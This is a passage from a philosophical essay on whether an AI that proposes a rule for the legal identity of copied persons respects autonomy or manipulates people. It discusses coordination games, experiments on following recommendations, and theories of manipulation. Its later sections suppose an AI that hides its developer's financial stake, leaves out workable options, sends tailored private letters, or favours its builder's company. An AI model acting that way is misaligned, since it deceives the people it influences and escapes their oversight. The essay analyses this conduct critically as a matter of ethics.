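The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason to accept something like the first claim. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* (1987), he imagines an operation that replaces some of the cells in your brain and body with exact duplicates. If it replaces 1 or 2 per cent, the person who wakes up is clearly you. If it replaces all of them, it destroys your body and builds an exact copy, and many people would say that the person who wakes up is somebody else who is exactly like you. Most people also believe that the question "Will that person be me?" always has a yes-or-no answer. If so, there must be a critical percentage, such as 49, beyond which replacing a few more cells would mean that you died. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. Nobody could discover the percentage either, because everyone who woke up would think he was you.

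Parfit's explanation is that a person is just a brain, a body and a connected series of thoughts and experiences. On his view, once you know how many cells the operation will replace and what the person who wakes up will be like, you know everything about the outcome. In the middle of the range, he calls it an empty question whether that person is you, since "yes" and "no" describe the same course of events. He compares it to a club that stops meeting, after which several people start a club with the same name and rules. Someone who insisted that it must really be either the old club or a new one would misunderstand what clubs are.

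Ana's case is not in the middle of the range, though. The woman in the old body has all of Ana's cells, and the copy in the new body has none. Parfit considers a replica made while the first person is still alive, and he grants that there seem to be good grounds for saying the replica is someone else. So his argument does not show that the original rule and the successor rule describe Ana's case equally well, and if anything it favours the original rule.

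Another of Parfit's cases suits the registrar better. Following the philosopher David Wiggins, he imagines that surgeons divide a person's brain and transplant the halves into two bodies. Neither resulting person has a better claim than the other to be the original person. The original rule would be useless here, since neither has the original body. The notes *What Matters in Survival* treat the question of which one the original person will be as empty, and compare it to asking what became of a political party that split. Parfit says that if he were about to divide, he should conclude that neither person would be him, but that this would be about as good as ordinary survival. He infers that identity is not what matters.

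If he is right, whether a rule gets Ana's identity correct matters less than people think. But this doesn't make the three rules equally good. Both women continue Ana's memories and character. If that gives Ana a reason to care equally about what happens to each of them, it also gives her a reason to prefer the shared rule to one that leaves either woman with nothing.

### Persons and practices

Conventionalists about personal identity go further than Parfit's argument about the middle cases. They hold that who counts as the same person over time depends partly on "person-directed practices", such as holding people responsible for what they did, letting them keep what they owned, and anticipating what will happen to them. Miller, in *Deciphering Person-identity Conventionalism*, explains that this reverses the usual order of explanation. Most people would say that I care specially about a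 certain future person because he will be me. Very roughly, a conventionalist says that he will be me because I care about him in that way. (Some conventionalists give most of the work to a person's own attitudes, and others to the practices of her community.)

Miller imagines two communities that know the same facts about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds a replica somewhere else. One community organises its practices around bodies, so its members say the traveller has died. The other organises them around memory and character, so its members say she has arrived. On Miller's view, each community is right about its own members, and neither is mistaken about the other's.

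Conventionalists disagree about what the practices do. On two of the versions that Miller describes, there are already several candidates for being Ana, such as a living human animal and a being held together by its psychology. On one, the meaning of the word "person" determines which candidate is Ana, and on the other, people's practices do. *How to be a Conventional Person* (Braddon-Mitchell and Miller 2004) defends a stronger version, on which persons are partly made up of the practices, much as a nation is made up of land, people and conventions. On a fourth version, there are strictly speaking no persons, and "person" is like "puppy", a word for something going through a phase.

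On any of these views, there may be no correct identity rule until people have the practices that make it correct, which would seem to help the registrar. But Miller warns against reading "convention" in David Lewis's sense, in which it hardly matters which option people settle on. It matters a great deal which conventions a society has for punishing wrongdoers, and the same is true of many person-directed practices. So even if people make an identity rule true by following it, the rule can still be bad, and the AI cannot defend its choice just by pointing out that there was no prior fact to get wrong.

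Conventionalists also doubt that anyone can change these practices by decree. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller imagine a law declaring that brown-haired people are not persons. At first, hardly anything would change. Brown-haired people would keep making plans and worrying about their futures, and their friends would still praise and blame them. These attitudes might disappear only after a long time and probably massive intervention. Similarly, the land registry could adopt the AI's rule overnight, but the woman in the old body would still remember Ana's wedding as her own. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, distinguish the question "Will I continue to exist?" from the question of who should inherit a person's bundle of roles, rights and duties. They think society has a large part in answering both. An announcement could answer the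 second much sooner than the first.

Existing practices may also favour one of the rules. According to Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, it is a settled convention that a person survives if someone in the future continues both her body and her psychology. The unsettled cases are those where someone continues only one of them. The woman in the old body continues both, so Ana seems to have survived as her, though it remains open whether the copy counts as Ana too. This seems to conflict with the successor rule, which does not count the woman in the old body as Ana. But the convention developed among people who never had to deal with a rival claimant, so it may not be decisive here. Miller also suspects that people might not know how they would treat a traveller until someone used the machine. If an AI named a rule before then, people might find out later that they had been disposed to follow a different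 one.

### If one of the rules is true

Other philosophers think an identity convention can get the facts wrong. In *Realism About Personal Identity Over Time*, Merricks (2001) argues that whether a person persists is never a matter of convention. He points out that nobody facing death would expect a change in the language to save her. Conventions can cause a death, as when a queen's order gets a man beheaded, but conventionalists make the stronger claim that a person's persistence partly consists in conventions. Merricks argues that her existence at any one time must then partly consist in them too. If she exists on Monday whatever the conventions are, and also exists on Tuesday whatever they are, then her existing on both days does not depend on convention. But a fully developed, conscious human organism is enough for there to be someone like you or me, and such an organism could live for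 an hour without any of the conventions that supposedly make persons. Merricks concludes that conventionalism is false.

He thinks the versions with several candidates are really forms of realism, because each candidate persists or perishes whatever people decide to call it. Kovacs, in *Diachronic Self-making*, agrees that persistence does not depend on us, and says convention settles only what words such as "I" refer to. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reply to Merricks by accepting the conclusion he finds incredible, that a conscious human being with no plans, no concern for her future and no sense that anything belonged to her would not be a person.

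Merricks seems to have the stronger argument. If Ana lost all concern for her future, her friends would think something terrible had happened to her, which suggests that she would still exist. But even if Braddon-Mitchell and Miller are right, their view doesn't help the registrar. The copy wakes up with all of Ana's plans and worries, so on either view the machine has left two people, each with something to lose.

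If realism is true, the AI might name a false rule, and salience would not prevent this. The bank manager's confidence that the registry will use the successor rule is not evidence that the copy is Ana. An AI might conceivably have worked out the correct theory of personal identity, but anyone who adopted its rule for that reason would not be responding to salience alone.

Realism does not settle which rule is true, either. Merricks's argument is compatible with the view that people persist through their bodies and the view that they persist through their psychology. It does create a difficulty for the shared rule, at least as a literal statement about identity. If both women were the same person as Ana, they would have to be the same person as each other, but they seem to be two people, since they can meet.

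A false identity rule might still be good enough for practical purposes. Merricks discusses a case in which the owner of the ship of Theseus dies, its planks are all replaced over the years, and his heirs claim the repaired ship from whoever has it. If there are several equally good candidates for being the ship, Merricks thinks people may settle its ownership by convention. But if people persist independently of convention, he thinks it is a mistake to treat their identity as conventional even for practical purposes, though he admits that this is controversial.

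Merricks's warning is more convincing about Ana's marriage than about her house. Houses and debts can pass from one person to another, so a society could give the copy Ana's house without claiming that the copy is Ana. It would then need a reason for taking the house from Ana while she was alive and wanted to keep it. The need to pick somebody is a weak reason if the choice is between an owner and a newcomer. Her husband would have a further complaint, because under the successor rule the authorities would tell him that the woman he married is a stranger, which would be false if realism is true and the woman in the old body is Ana.

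### When one rule pays less

Suppose that no identity rule is the true one, which would favour the registrar. One of the women could still do worse under one rule than under another. In the following unequal version of the case, Ana named the copy as her successor, and the payoffs are invented.

| Rule that both women use | Woman in the old body | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 10 | 4 |
| Shared rule | 7 | 7 |
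| Successor rule | 4 | 10 |
| Different rules | 0 | 0 |

The copy gets a payoff of 4 under the original rule because even a clear statement that she owns nothing benefits her. She can rent a flat and open a bank account, and Ana's lender cannot pursue her. If the two women use different rules, they spend their money on lawyers and neither can sell the house.

Each of the three rules is still a coordination equilibrium in Lewis's sense, since both women would be worse off if either woman alone switched to another rule. But the rules are no longer equally workable, because each woman has a good reason to prefer one of the rules.

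Now suppose the AI names the original rule. The copy thinks that the other woman will follow it with probability *q*, and will otherwise hold out for the shared rule. Complying is worth 4*q* to the copy, and insisting on the shared rule is worth 7(1 − *q*). She should comply when

4*q* > 7(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 7/11, or about 0.64.

The woman in the old body needs much less assurance. Complying is worth 10 to her if the copy also complies, so she should comply once she thinks the chance of that is above 7/17, or about 0.41. A convincing announcement could easily raise both of their estimates above these thresholds. At *q* = 0.9, the copy can expect 3.6 from complying and only 0.7 from holding out.

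The announcement can therefore hold the copy to a rule that is worse for her than another they could both have used, without any threat or argument. She is still better off than with no guidance. If both women chose at random among the three rules, each could expect (10 + 7 + 4)/9, or about 2.3. So she may truthfully say both that the AI's proposal helped her and that it cheated her of 3.

The day before the copying, Ana might have been indifferent among the rules if she cared equally about both women, because the total was 14 under each. If she also disliked inequality between them, she would have chosen the shared rule. Even if she was indifferent, the women who woke up the next day could still care which rule was used.

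### Following a recommendation that costs you

*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) reports an experiment on how people treat recommendations when their interests conflict. The 192 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, each played 40 rounds of a game like Hawk/Dove. If both players gave way, they earned 7 each, and if both insisted, they earned nothing. If only one insisted, that player earned 9 and the other 3. In 20 of the rounds, a computer privately recommended a move to each player, who was free to ignore it. The experimenters announced in advance how likely each pair of recommendations was, and tested four sets of odds.

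"Nash" recommendations always told one player to insist and the other to give way. "Good" ones did this two-thirds of the time and otherwise told both to give way. "Bad" ones told both players to insist in one round out of five and only one to insist in the rest. "Very good" ones told both to give way 80% of the time. The last column of the table shows how often players would have matched the recommendations by chance if they had ignored them and randomised as game theory predicts.

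| Recommendations | Average payoff if both always follow | Followed | Matched by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.3 | 73% | 53% |
| Nash | 6.0 | 67% | 50% |
| Bad | 4.8 | 54% | 48% |
| Very good | 6.8 | 60% | 58% |

Players who randomise without recommendations can expect 5.4. The good and Nash recommendations improve on this, and each player does best to follow them if the other does, so it is not surprising that they had the most influence. The bad recommendations also reward a player for following if the other follows, but they leave both worse off than having no recommendations. The very good ones would have earned everyone more if both players obeyed, but a player told to give way could expect 8 from insisting if the other obeyed, and only about 6.6 from obeying. Participants gradually learned to ignore them, which is fairly good evidence that they were not just trying to please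 the experimenters.

A biased identity rule can pass both tests, because neither checks whether a fairer rule was available. In the unequal version of Ana's case, each woman does best to follow the named rule if the other does, and any common rule is better for both than picking at random. In the Nash condition, players whom the computer told to give way did so 78% of the time, although this left them with 3 while their partners got 9.

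People do follow recommendations less when the payoffs are more unequal. *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* (Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2018) reports an experiment in which 288 participants in Istanbul played games where two people had to choose different actions to earn anything. In each round, a computer suggested the better-paid action to one player, chosen with even odds, and the worse-paid action to the other. In one of the six games the payoffs were 10 and 4, the same as for Ana's two branches when the choice is between the original rule and the successor rule.

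In that game, the unfavoured player followed the suggestion 67% of the time. The rate rose to 84% when the payoffs were 10 and 7, and fell to 47% at 10 and 1 and 41% at 13 and 1. Favoured players followed their suggestions 87% to 94% of the time in all six games, so the unfavoured players almost certainly saw which outcome stood out.

Anbarcı and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of getting less than someone else. Suppose a player subtracts α points from her own payoff for each point the other player is ahead. Accepting 4 while the other gets 10 is worth 4 − 6α to her. If she expects the other player to obey, refusing is worth 0 because both get nothing, so she accepts only if α is below 2/3. If she would get 1 and the other player 13, she accepts only if α is below 1/12, so even a slight dislike of getting less would make her refuse.

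This explanation is less certain for the most unequal games. At 13 and 1, about 8% of favoured players departed from their suggestions, so an unfavoured player who refused had about an 8% chance of winning 13. Refusing was therefore worth roughly 1.1 and following 0.9, so some players who refused may just have been gambling. At 10 and 4, however, following was worth about 3.8 and refusing only about 0.6, and a third of the choices were still refusals. Many of those players probably minded the inequality enough to accept a lower expected payoff to avoid it.

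Like the players who followed the spinner, these players had even odds in every round, but the woman who loses under an AI's rule does not. Anbarcı and colleagues cite an experiment by Kurz and colleagues in which giving one player better odds made little difference to compliance, so people may tolerate more bias than one would expect. They also quote Schelling's remark that the white line down the middle of a road could be well off centre before drivers on the narrow side gained by ignoring it. The fact that drivers obeyed the line would therefore not show that it was in the right place.

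### Who might lose under each rule

Counting two payoffs per rule leaves out most of the people an identity rule affects, and the totals may not be equal once they are included. Under the original rule, the copy remembers working for years to pay for the house but starts again with nothing. Under the successor rule, either woman may lose, depending on whom Ana named. The shared rule protects both from destitution but exposes each to the other's decisions. If one of them borrows against the house to start a restaurant, the other may lose her home when it fails. An informal mailing-list post, *Re: Uploading (Who is Who?)*, suggests a fourth option, which is to divide the possessions equitably between the copies and renegotiate marriages. This would avoid some of these problems.

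Ana's spouse has different interests. The original rule lets him stay married to the woman whose body he has always known, but it leaves him with another woman who loves him and remembers their wedding. The shared rule gives him two wives when he agreed to marry one person. Under the successor rule, Ana can decide whom he is married to by filling in a form, and he may not know what she wrote. Another informal page, *Should Duplication Be Permitted?*, considers a law against having more than one active copy of a person. That law would spare spouses the problem, but it would also forbid something that other people might badly want.

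The bank would like the shared rule, which gives it two debtors, but it could lose heavily under the others. It lent money to Ana partly because of what she could earn, and now two women have her skills. Under the original rule, someone who was ill and deeply in debt could have a healthy copy made, and the copy would owe nothing. Under the successor rule, she could name as her successor a branch that was about to leave the country for good, and the branch that stayed would owe nothing. Lenders would foresee these tricks and charge more for loans, so people who never used the machine would also pay more.

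The bank cannot count on people's intuitions to protect it. UC Santa Barbara's *When brain leaves body does identity move* reports a 2023 study by the psychologist John Protzko and colleagues on whether debts follow the mind or the body when the two separate. The answer depended on whom they asked. According to UC Santa Barbara Magazine's *Altered States*, they asked lawyers, accountants, bankers and laypeople about brain transplants. Those cases may not have involved two people with the same memories, which is the harder problem for Ana's bank.

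People who have not yet been made have the least say in which rule is adopted, and they may have the most at stake. When the AI makes its announcement, nobody has used the machine yet, so everyone who hears it is in an original body. They would naturally favour the original rule, which guarantees that they keep what they have. That rule would also make copying cheap for them, because a copy would have no claim on their property. An employer might pay a skilled surgeon to have fifty copies made, each of whom would own nothing and need a job immediately. Under the shared rule, the surgeon would probably refuse, because she would have to share her house and savings with all fifty.

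The fifty might never have existed under the shared rule, so it is hard to say that the original rule made them worse off. But from the moment they woke up, they would have a good reason to want a different rule, and by then everybody else would expect them to follow the original one.

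## Whether the proposal respects autonomy or manipulates

The surgeon's fifty copies object to the original rule because it leaves them with nothing. Suppose instead that the three identity rules are equally workable, so nobody has that complaint. People might still object to how they came to adopt the one the AI proposed. They might feel that the AI had made a decision that was theirs to make, or that it had manipulated them.

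Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own judgement and values, and taking a decision away from people threatens it. Manipulation is influence that works by trickery, undue pressure or bypassing a person's reasoning. The two problems often occur together, but an honest AI could still threaten people's autonomy by having too much say in what they decide.

### The argument that nothing is lost

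Someone who wanted to defend the AI could argue as follows.

1. Nobody affected prefers any of the three rules to the others.
2. Something has to select a rule, and whatever it is will influence people.
3. The AI overrides nobody's choice, since everyone is free to ignore it.
4. People lose autonomy only if someone overrides their choice or leaves them with something they like less.
5. So nobody loses any autonomy when the AI names a rule.

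This seems right in many small cases. If four friends can't choose between two equally good cafés and a passer-by suggests one, none of them loses any significant freedom. The claim is less convincing when a powerful AI proposes a convention to a whole society.

People who are indifferent among the rules may still care who picks one. Suppose a couple like the names Alice and Ruth equally and can't decide. The midwife tells all the relatives that the baby is called Alice, and everyone starts using the name. The parents like the name and could still insist on Ruth, but they have every right to be annoyed that she chose for them. The AI has a better excuse than the midwife, because choosing an identity rule for everyone was never up to any one person, so if the AI took that decision from anyone, it took it from everyone collectively.

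People can be manipulated even when they are indifferent to the outcome, though some definitions imply otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes the political theorist Robert Goodin, who tests for manipulation by asking whether an influence is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the "putative will" of the people subject to it. An influence can't be contrary to the will of someone who has no preference. In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), the philosopher Robert Noggle describes manipulation more broadly, as getting a person to do something he was not initially inclined to do, which can include people who were not inclined to do anything in particular. The broader description seems better. A magician who makes you pick the seven of clubs has manipulated you even if you didn't care which card you took, though you don't mind because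 you came to see a magic show.

Something has to select a rule, but that does not make every deliberate influence on the choice acceptable. In an example from the encyclopedia, a man called Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers are bound to bump into each other. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The rival was going to be jostled anyway, but that does not make it all right for Jones to push him off the train. However, the rival wanted to stay on the train, whereas in the pure case the AI doesn't push anyone away from a rule they wanted, so it may not need the excuse that some influence was inevitable.

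### When the selector has aims

A defender of the AI might reply that chance would otherwise have picked the rule. Perhaps a popular film would have featured a copied heiress, and everyone would have adopted the rule her family used. Nobody would think the film had violated their autonomy, so the defender would say they have no more reason to complain about the AI.

In *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, Douglas examines this style of argument. He starts with a cafeteria whose staff put healthy food at eye level so that customers will choose it. Their defenders say that some food has to go at eye level, so the staff are only replacing one influence with another of the same kind, which wrongs nobody. Douglas then imagines that the staff instead spray the air with a safe drug that gives customers a mild desire for vegetables. Most people would find this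 much worse. But the chemistry of people's brains and surroundings influences their appetites all the time, so the staff could offer the same defence. Douglas argues that if it works for the food placement, it also works for the drug.

The defence of the AI, that chance would have influenced people anyway, has the same weakness. It could also be used to defend an AI that released a drug making everyone feel slightly drawn to the successor rule. What stands out to people always depends partly on brain chemistry, so the AI could say that it had merely replaced one chemical influence with another. Anyone who objects to the drug needs a better defence of the announcement.

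Douglas discusses two differences that might matter between deliberate influences and the accidental ones they replace. First, deliberate influences may push people in a different direction. This is bad for a customer who really wanted chips and is steered away from them, but it matters little if people are indifferent among the rules. Second, deliberate influences are intended. Douglas quotes Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who hold that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even where people's unshaped choices would have been just as flawed.

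This seems to do little harm if it happens once and the AI wants only to help people coordinate. But suppose that over several years the AI settles ten questions, each with two equally workable answers, one of which is slightly better for the company that built it. If fair coins settled the questions, the company would get the answer that favours it on about five of them, and on all ten with a probability of (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. An AI that favours the company would give it all ten every time. People may be indifferent about each answer taken separately and still have good reason to object to the combination, which might leave every bank and registry dependent on that company's software.

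Unlike a die, an AI can also respond to what people do. It might give its critics a worse rule next time, or it might listen to the woman in the old body, reconsider, and propose a rule that lets her keep her home. Whether people are better off with an AI than with chance depends on what the AI is trying to do and whether they can hold it to that.

### Free to ignore it

The AI's defender can still say that the AI overrides nobody's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Buss argues that even manipulation usually leaves its target to make her own choice, and so doesn't undermine her autonomy. One reply is that a person who chooses on false information is less able to achieve her own ends, which is also a loss of autonomy. Joseph Raz thought that manipulation leaves people's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". If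 so, the defender is wrong to assume that people lose autonomy only when someone overrides their choices.

In a coordination problem, the freedom to ignore the AI is also worth less than it sounds. The encyclopedia describes a case by Joel Rudinow in which a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer brings him in. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but her hospital's rules force her to admit anyone at an officer's request. The man tricked the officer, but he got the psychiatrist to admit him by leaving her no choice, without changing her mind about anything. The political scientist William Riker called this kind of tactic "structuring the world so you can win".

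The woman in the old body is in the psychiatrist's position. Even if she ignores the AI's announcement, she can still lose her house because the bank and the registry have acted on it. This doesn't yet prove that the AI has manipulated her, because anyone who starts a convention changes the situation of people who would rather not join in, and the man in Rudinow's case was lying. Still, "you were free to ignore it" is a poor reply to her, though it is a fair one to the manager and the registrar.

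Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) supplies a more general objection. It argues that people are unfree if they are dominated, that is, subject to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not it does. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives a harsh order. The slave can still act freely only as long as the master allows it. Likewise, the AI may have named a good rule, but people would have followed whichever of the three it named. The woman in the old body lost her house because of a choice that nobody could check, and a branch who kept her house would have been merely lucky.

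Naming a rule can count as interference in Pettit's sense, which is fairly broad and includes fixing the agenda and rigging the consequences of what people do. Once the AI has named the successor rule, a couple who organise their affairs by the original rule will find that no bank recognises the arrangement. The AI's power has limits. People would probably refuse if it announced that its developers owned every copy, and an AI that most people distrusted might be unable to start any convention. But people will follow a rule that treats some of them worse than another workable rule would, so the AI still has considerable power over which rule they adopt.

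Domination is the most serious difficulty for the argument that nothing is lost, because it remains even if the AI is honest, nobody prefers another rule and the choice turns out well. But domination comes in degrees. Pettit doesn't object to power that the people subject to it can control, so the AI would dominate people much less if they could contest its proposal before anyone relied on it, or if it had to choose from a list they had drawn up. One suggestion about one rule is also less worrying than a regular practice of waiting for the AI's suggestions.

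### Options that nobody discusses

An AI might have power over which rules people consider as well as over which one they choose. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz describe the first kind of power in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). They imagine a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits through it in silence. He may fear looking disloyal, or he may think nobody would agree with him. Nobody outvotes him, so anyone who looked only at the faculty's decisions would miss whatever kept him from objecting.

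Steven Lukes went further in *Power* (1974), arguing that power may also work by keeping people from having grievances, because they think the present arrangement is natural or cannot imagine an alternative. One of his main examples is Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against pollution in 1949, while Gary, where U.S. Steel was the dominant employer, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had kept the issue off the political agenda for years without the company having to do much.

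These ideas apply closely to the AI, because it speaks before most people have thought about the question. Someone might have been about to suggest dividing Ana's property between the two women. After the announcement, he can expect to be alone in his view, like the professor, so he has little reason to speak. If the AI has settled such matters before, it may influence the outcome even before it makes a proposal, because people waiting for it may not bother to look for alternatives.

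Claims like this are hard to prove because they concern what people would have thought in other circumstances. Crenson could at least compare Gary with a neighboring town, but no such comparison is possible if one AI addresses the whole world at once. Still, people can reasonably worry about this power without knowing which rule they would otherwise have preferred, and the claim that they are indifferent among the rules means less if they have heard of only one.

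### Four accounts of manipulation

None of this makes the AI a manipulator. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most of their accounts into three groups, which treat it as bypassing a person's reasoning, as trickery or as pressure. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, a popular version of the first idea that is different enough to treat separately.

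If manipulation has to bypass reasoning altogether, few things count as manipulation. A subliminal message that made people buy Coke would count, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. Ordinary guilt trips and nagging would not, since the victim thinks about them a good deal. The bank manager also thinks about the announcement, working out what the registry will probably do and adjusting her plans, so the AI has not bypassed her reasoning.

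On the hidden-influence account, people are manipulated when they are unaware of an influence on them and could not easily notice it. In the pure case, the influence is almost the opposite of hidden, because the announcement works only if everybody knows about it. One objection in the encyclopedia is that nagging isn't hidden either, yet people commonly call it manipulation, so a public influence may still be manipulative.

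Noggle prefers the trickery account. To trick someone, on this view, is to give her a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or to make her pay too much attention to something unimportant. In *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), he applies this to salience. Making a fact stand out is manipulative if it becomes more prominent than its importance to the decision warrants, but not if the fact is true and important. This is more favourable to the AI than to the cafeteria, because putting a salad at eye level doesn't make it any better for you. In a coordination problem, the fact that everyone has just heard a particular rule named is important because it is evidence about which rule they will use, and the more that fact stands out, the more prominence it warrants.

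Some philosophers treat manipulation as a form of pressure that falls between persuasion, which exerts none, and coercion, which exerts so much that nobody could reasonably resist. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give the example of a patient who is not convinced that he should take a drug, but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. Noggle thinks salience nudges do not appear manipulative on this account, but a proposal from a powerful AI might be an exception. If the AI also runs the hospitals and the power grid, people may adopt its rule to stay on good terms with it, even though it has not threatened anyone. If it will treat people the same whether or not they adopt the rule, it would do well to say so.

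An influence can be worrying even when everybody reasons well. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that the shortcuts people use when nudged are often good rules to reason with. But the designer of a nudge can rely on this to have people guide themselves towards the designer's own ends. The bank manager makes no mistake when she adopts the successor rule, but if the AI wanted her to adopt it for its own purposes, it used her good reasoning to serve them.

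### An open pick and a hidden stake

The AI could guard against much of this by telling people that it chose the successor rule by a random draw, that the other rules would have done equally well, and that it named one only so that people could coordinate. If all this is true, the announcement isn't manipulation on any of the four accounts, unless people are afraid to ignore it. People would probably still follow the AI's pick, as they followed a spinner in McAdams and Nadler's experiment. The AI's honesty does not remove the worry about domination, because it could have refused to make a draw or drawn from a shorter list.

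Now suppose the AI proposed the successor rule because its developer sells the software people use to register their successors, and the AI concealed this. Everything it said in public was true, and the rule is as workable as the others. Does the omission matter?

Kuang, Weber and Dana (2007), in *How effective is advice from interested parties*, tested whether people care about an adviser's stake when they need to coordinate. Pairs of students chose separately among three options. If they matched, each earned $3 for the best option, $2.50 for the middle one or $2 for the worst. If they didn't match, they earned nothing. A third student made no choice but earned $2.50 if the pair matched on the middle option, and the pair knew this. In some sessions this student advised the pair, and always recommended the middle option. In others, the same advice came from a student who had already collected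 a flat fee and had no stake in the result.

| Source of the advice | Players who chose the middle option |
|---|---|
| No advice | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| The student who stood to gain | 20 of 32 (63%) |
| A neutral student | 26 of 32 (81%) |

Many players chose the middle option without any advice, probably because they wanted the third student to earn something. In a version of the game without a third student, nobody chose it until the experimenter recommended it, and then half did. Advice from the student who stood to gain had almost no effect, while the neutral student's advice raised the share of players choosing the middle option by 20 percentage points.

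The evidence is suggestive but weak. The samples were small, and the difference between the two advisers only just reached significance in a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.05). The instructions also told players that the neutral student had understood the game "very clearly" but didn't describe the other adviser this way, so some of the difference may come from trust in the neutral student's competence. And following the advice cost players 50 cents each compared with their best option, whereas choosing between equally workable rules by definition leaves no one worse off.

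Still, if people follow an adviser less when they know it has a stake, an AI with a stake has a motive to hide it. If it does, the people who follow its advice do so partly on the false assumption that it is disinterested, so the AI has manipulated them on the trickery account. Hiding the stake also counts as manipulation on versions of the hidden-influence account that require only a hidden intention, because the announcement was public but its purpose was hidden. According to the philosopher Massimo Renzo, manipulation is wrong even when the victim loses nothing, because the manipulator uses people's own ability to act on reasons to serve his ends, and so treats them as tools.

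Disclosure of an AI's stake gives people a real choice only if it comes before the convention has formed. In Kuang and colleagues' experiment, given how the others chose, players did better by following even the adviser with a stake. The middle option was worth 5 points and 62.5% of the other players chose it, so it yielded about 3.1 points on average. The best option was worth 6 points, but only 37.5% chose it, so it yielded about 2.3. Players who refused out of suspicion therefore lost money. Similarly, if a journalist reveals the AI's stake five years after the announcement, the manager will be indignant but will keep using the successor rule because everyone else does.

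### Leaving out workable rules

Suppose instead that the AI has no stake, but says that the only workable rules are the original rule and the successor rule, and recommends the successor rule. People who might have liked the shared rule never consider it. This is plain trickery, because the AI has given them a false belief about their options. It is also hidden influence, because they can't easily notice that an option was left out.

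It is harder to judge an AI that says nothing about the other rules. It can't list them all, because there are endless workable rules, including one that gives Ana's standing to the older body on odd dates and the newer one on even dates. Nobody would feel cheated to learn that the AI had left that one out, but they might well if it had left out the shared rule or dividing the property. A reasonable standard is that the AI should mention the alternatives a fair number of people would take seriously. It can mostly meet this standard with one sentence that names a rule and says others would work.

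### A private reason for everyone

In another variant, the AI writes to each person separately, with a different reason to adopt the successor rule. It tells the bank manager that the rule will reduce defaults, Ana's husband that it respects her wishes, and the registrar that it will halve his paperwork. Each reason may be true. What is wrong with giving people reasons they care about?

An AI can sometimes send people different letters about the same proposal without manipulating them, just as a good doctor explains the same treatment differently to different patients. But if the AI tells banks that the rule is good for lenders and tells borrowers that it is good for debtors, at least one group probably has a misleading picture. Since the letters are private, neither group can easily find out. One test is whether the letters would still persuade people if the AI published them all side by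 side. If each person would change her mind on seeing what the others received, the AI was relying on their ignorance, which is manipulation on the hidden-influence account and probably on the trickery account too.

The private letters also work differently from the announcement, because they persuade people that a rule is best, whereas the announcement makes the rule salient and so changes what people expect others to do. If the AI writes only to the manager, she may become convinced that the successor rule is best and still not know which rule the registry will use. If it persuades everyone separately, they will all use the same rule, but because each of them prefers it. The AI would then have given a preference to people who had been indifferent among the rules, without their being able to discuss it with one another.

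*Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues, 2025) compares private and shared advice from algorithms. In the first experiment, 107 people in Britain played sellers in groups of three. Each set a price between 10 and 100, and the one with the lowest price earned that amount while the others earned nothing. Competition should push prices down to 10, but an algorithm recommended prices averaging 55. Some participants received their own recommendation, and others received one that their whole group shared. Private advice raised starting prices by nearly 7 points compared with no advice, though the effect was significant only in a one-tailed test. Shared advice made no detectable difference at the start. With both kinds of advice, prices then fell as the sellers learned to undercut one another.

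In the second experiment, 129 people chose how much to produce over 25 rounds. When an algorithm privately recommended producing less than competition would call for, groups cut their output without communicating and earned more at the expense of their imaginary customers. The researchers hadn't told them the advice was biased. An AI might similarly help everyone in an original body settle on a rule that suits them at the expense of copies who don't exist yet.

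The study by Rebholz and colleagues does not show that private letters would establish an identity rule better than an announcement. Its sellers were competing, so a seller who knew what the algorithm had told her rivals could use that knowledge to undercut them, whereas the bank manager would use it to match the registry. Rebholz and colleagues also did not test why private advice had more influence, and they suggest that the word "individualized" may simply have made the advice sound better.

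AI systems have also become very persuasive, matching or beating human persuaders in some experiments. These results have little bearing on salience, which requires no eloquence, but they make the pure case less likely. An AI this persuasive would have to hold back deliberately to influence people through salience alone. It might also talk the woman in the old body out of a good complaint, and people would then take her silence as evidence that the rules were equally workable.

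An AI might write manipulative letters without anyone intending it to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps whichever ones get users to do what its owners want. It could end up with tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. If manipulation requires intent, perhaps the algorithm isn't manipulating anyone, or does so only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk avoids the problem by defining manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer doesn't care whether its method shows people real reasons. This seems the most useful account for an AI that its developers trained to get proposals adopted, because someone should have checked how it was getting its results, whatever goes on inside it.

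### Claiming that the rule is true

Finally, suppose the AI announces that the successor rule is the correct theory of personal identity and that the copy really is Ana. If no rule is true, the announcement is false. If one is true, philosophers still disagree about which, and the AI would need a very good argument to claim certainty. Either way, the announcement gives people a reason to think the rule is better than the others, so it no longer relies on salience alone.

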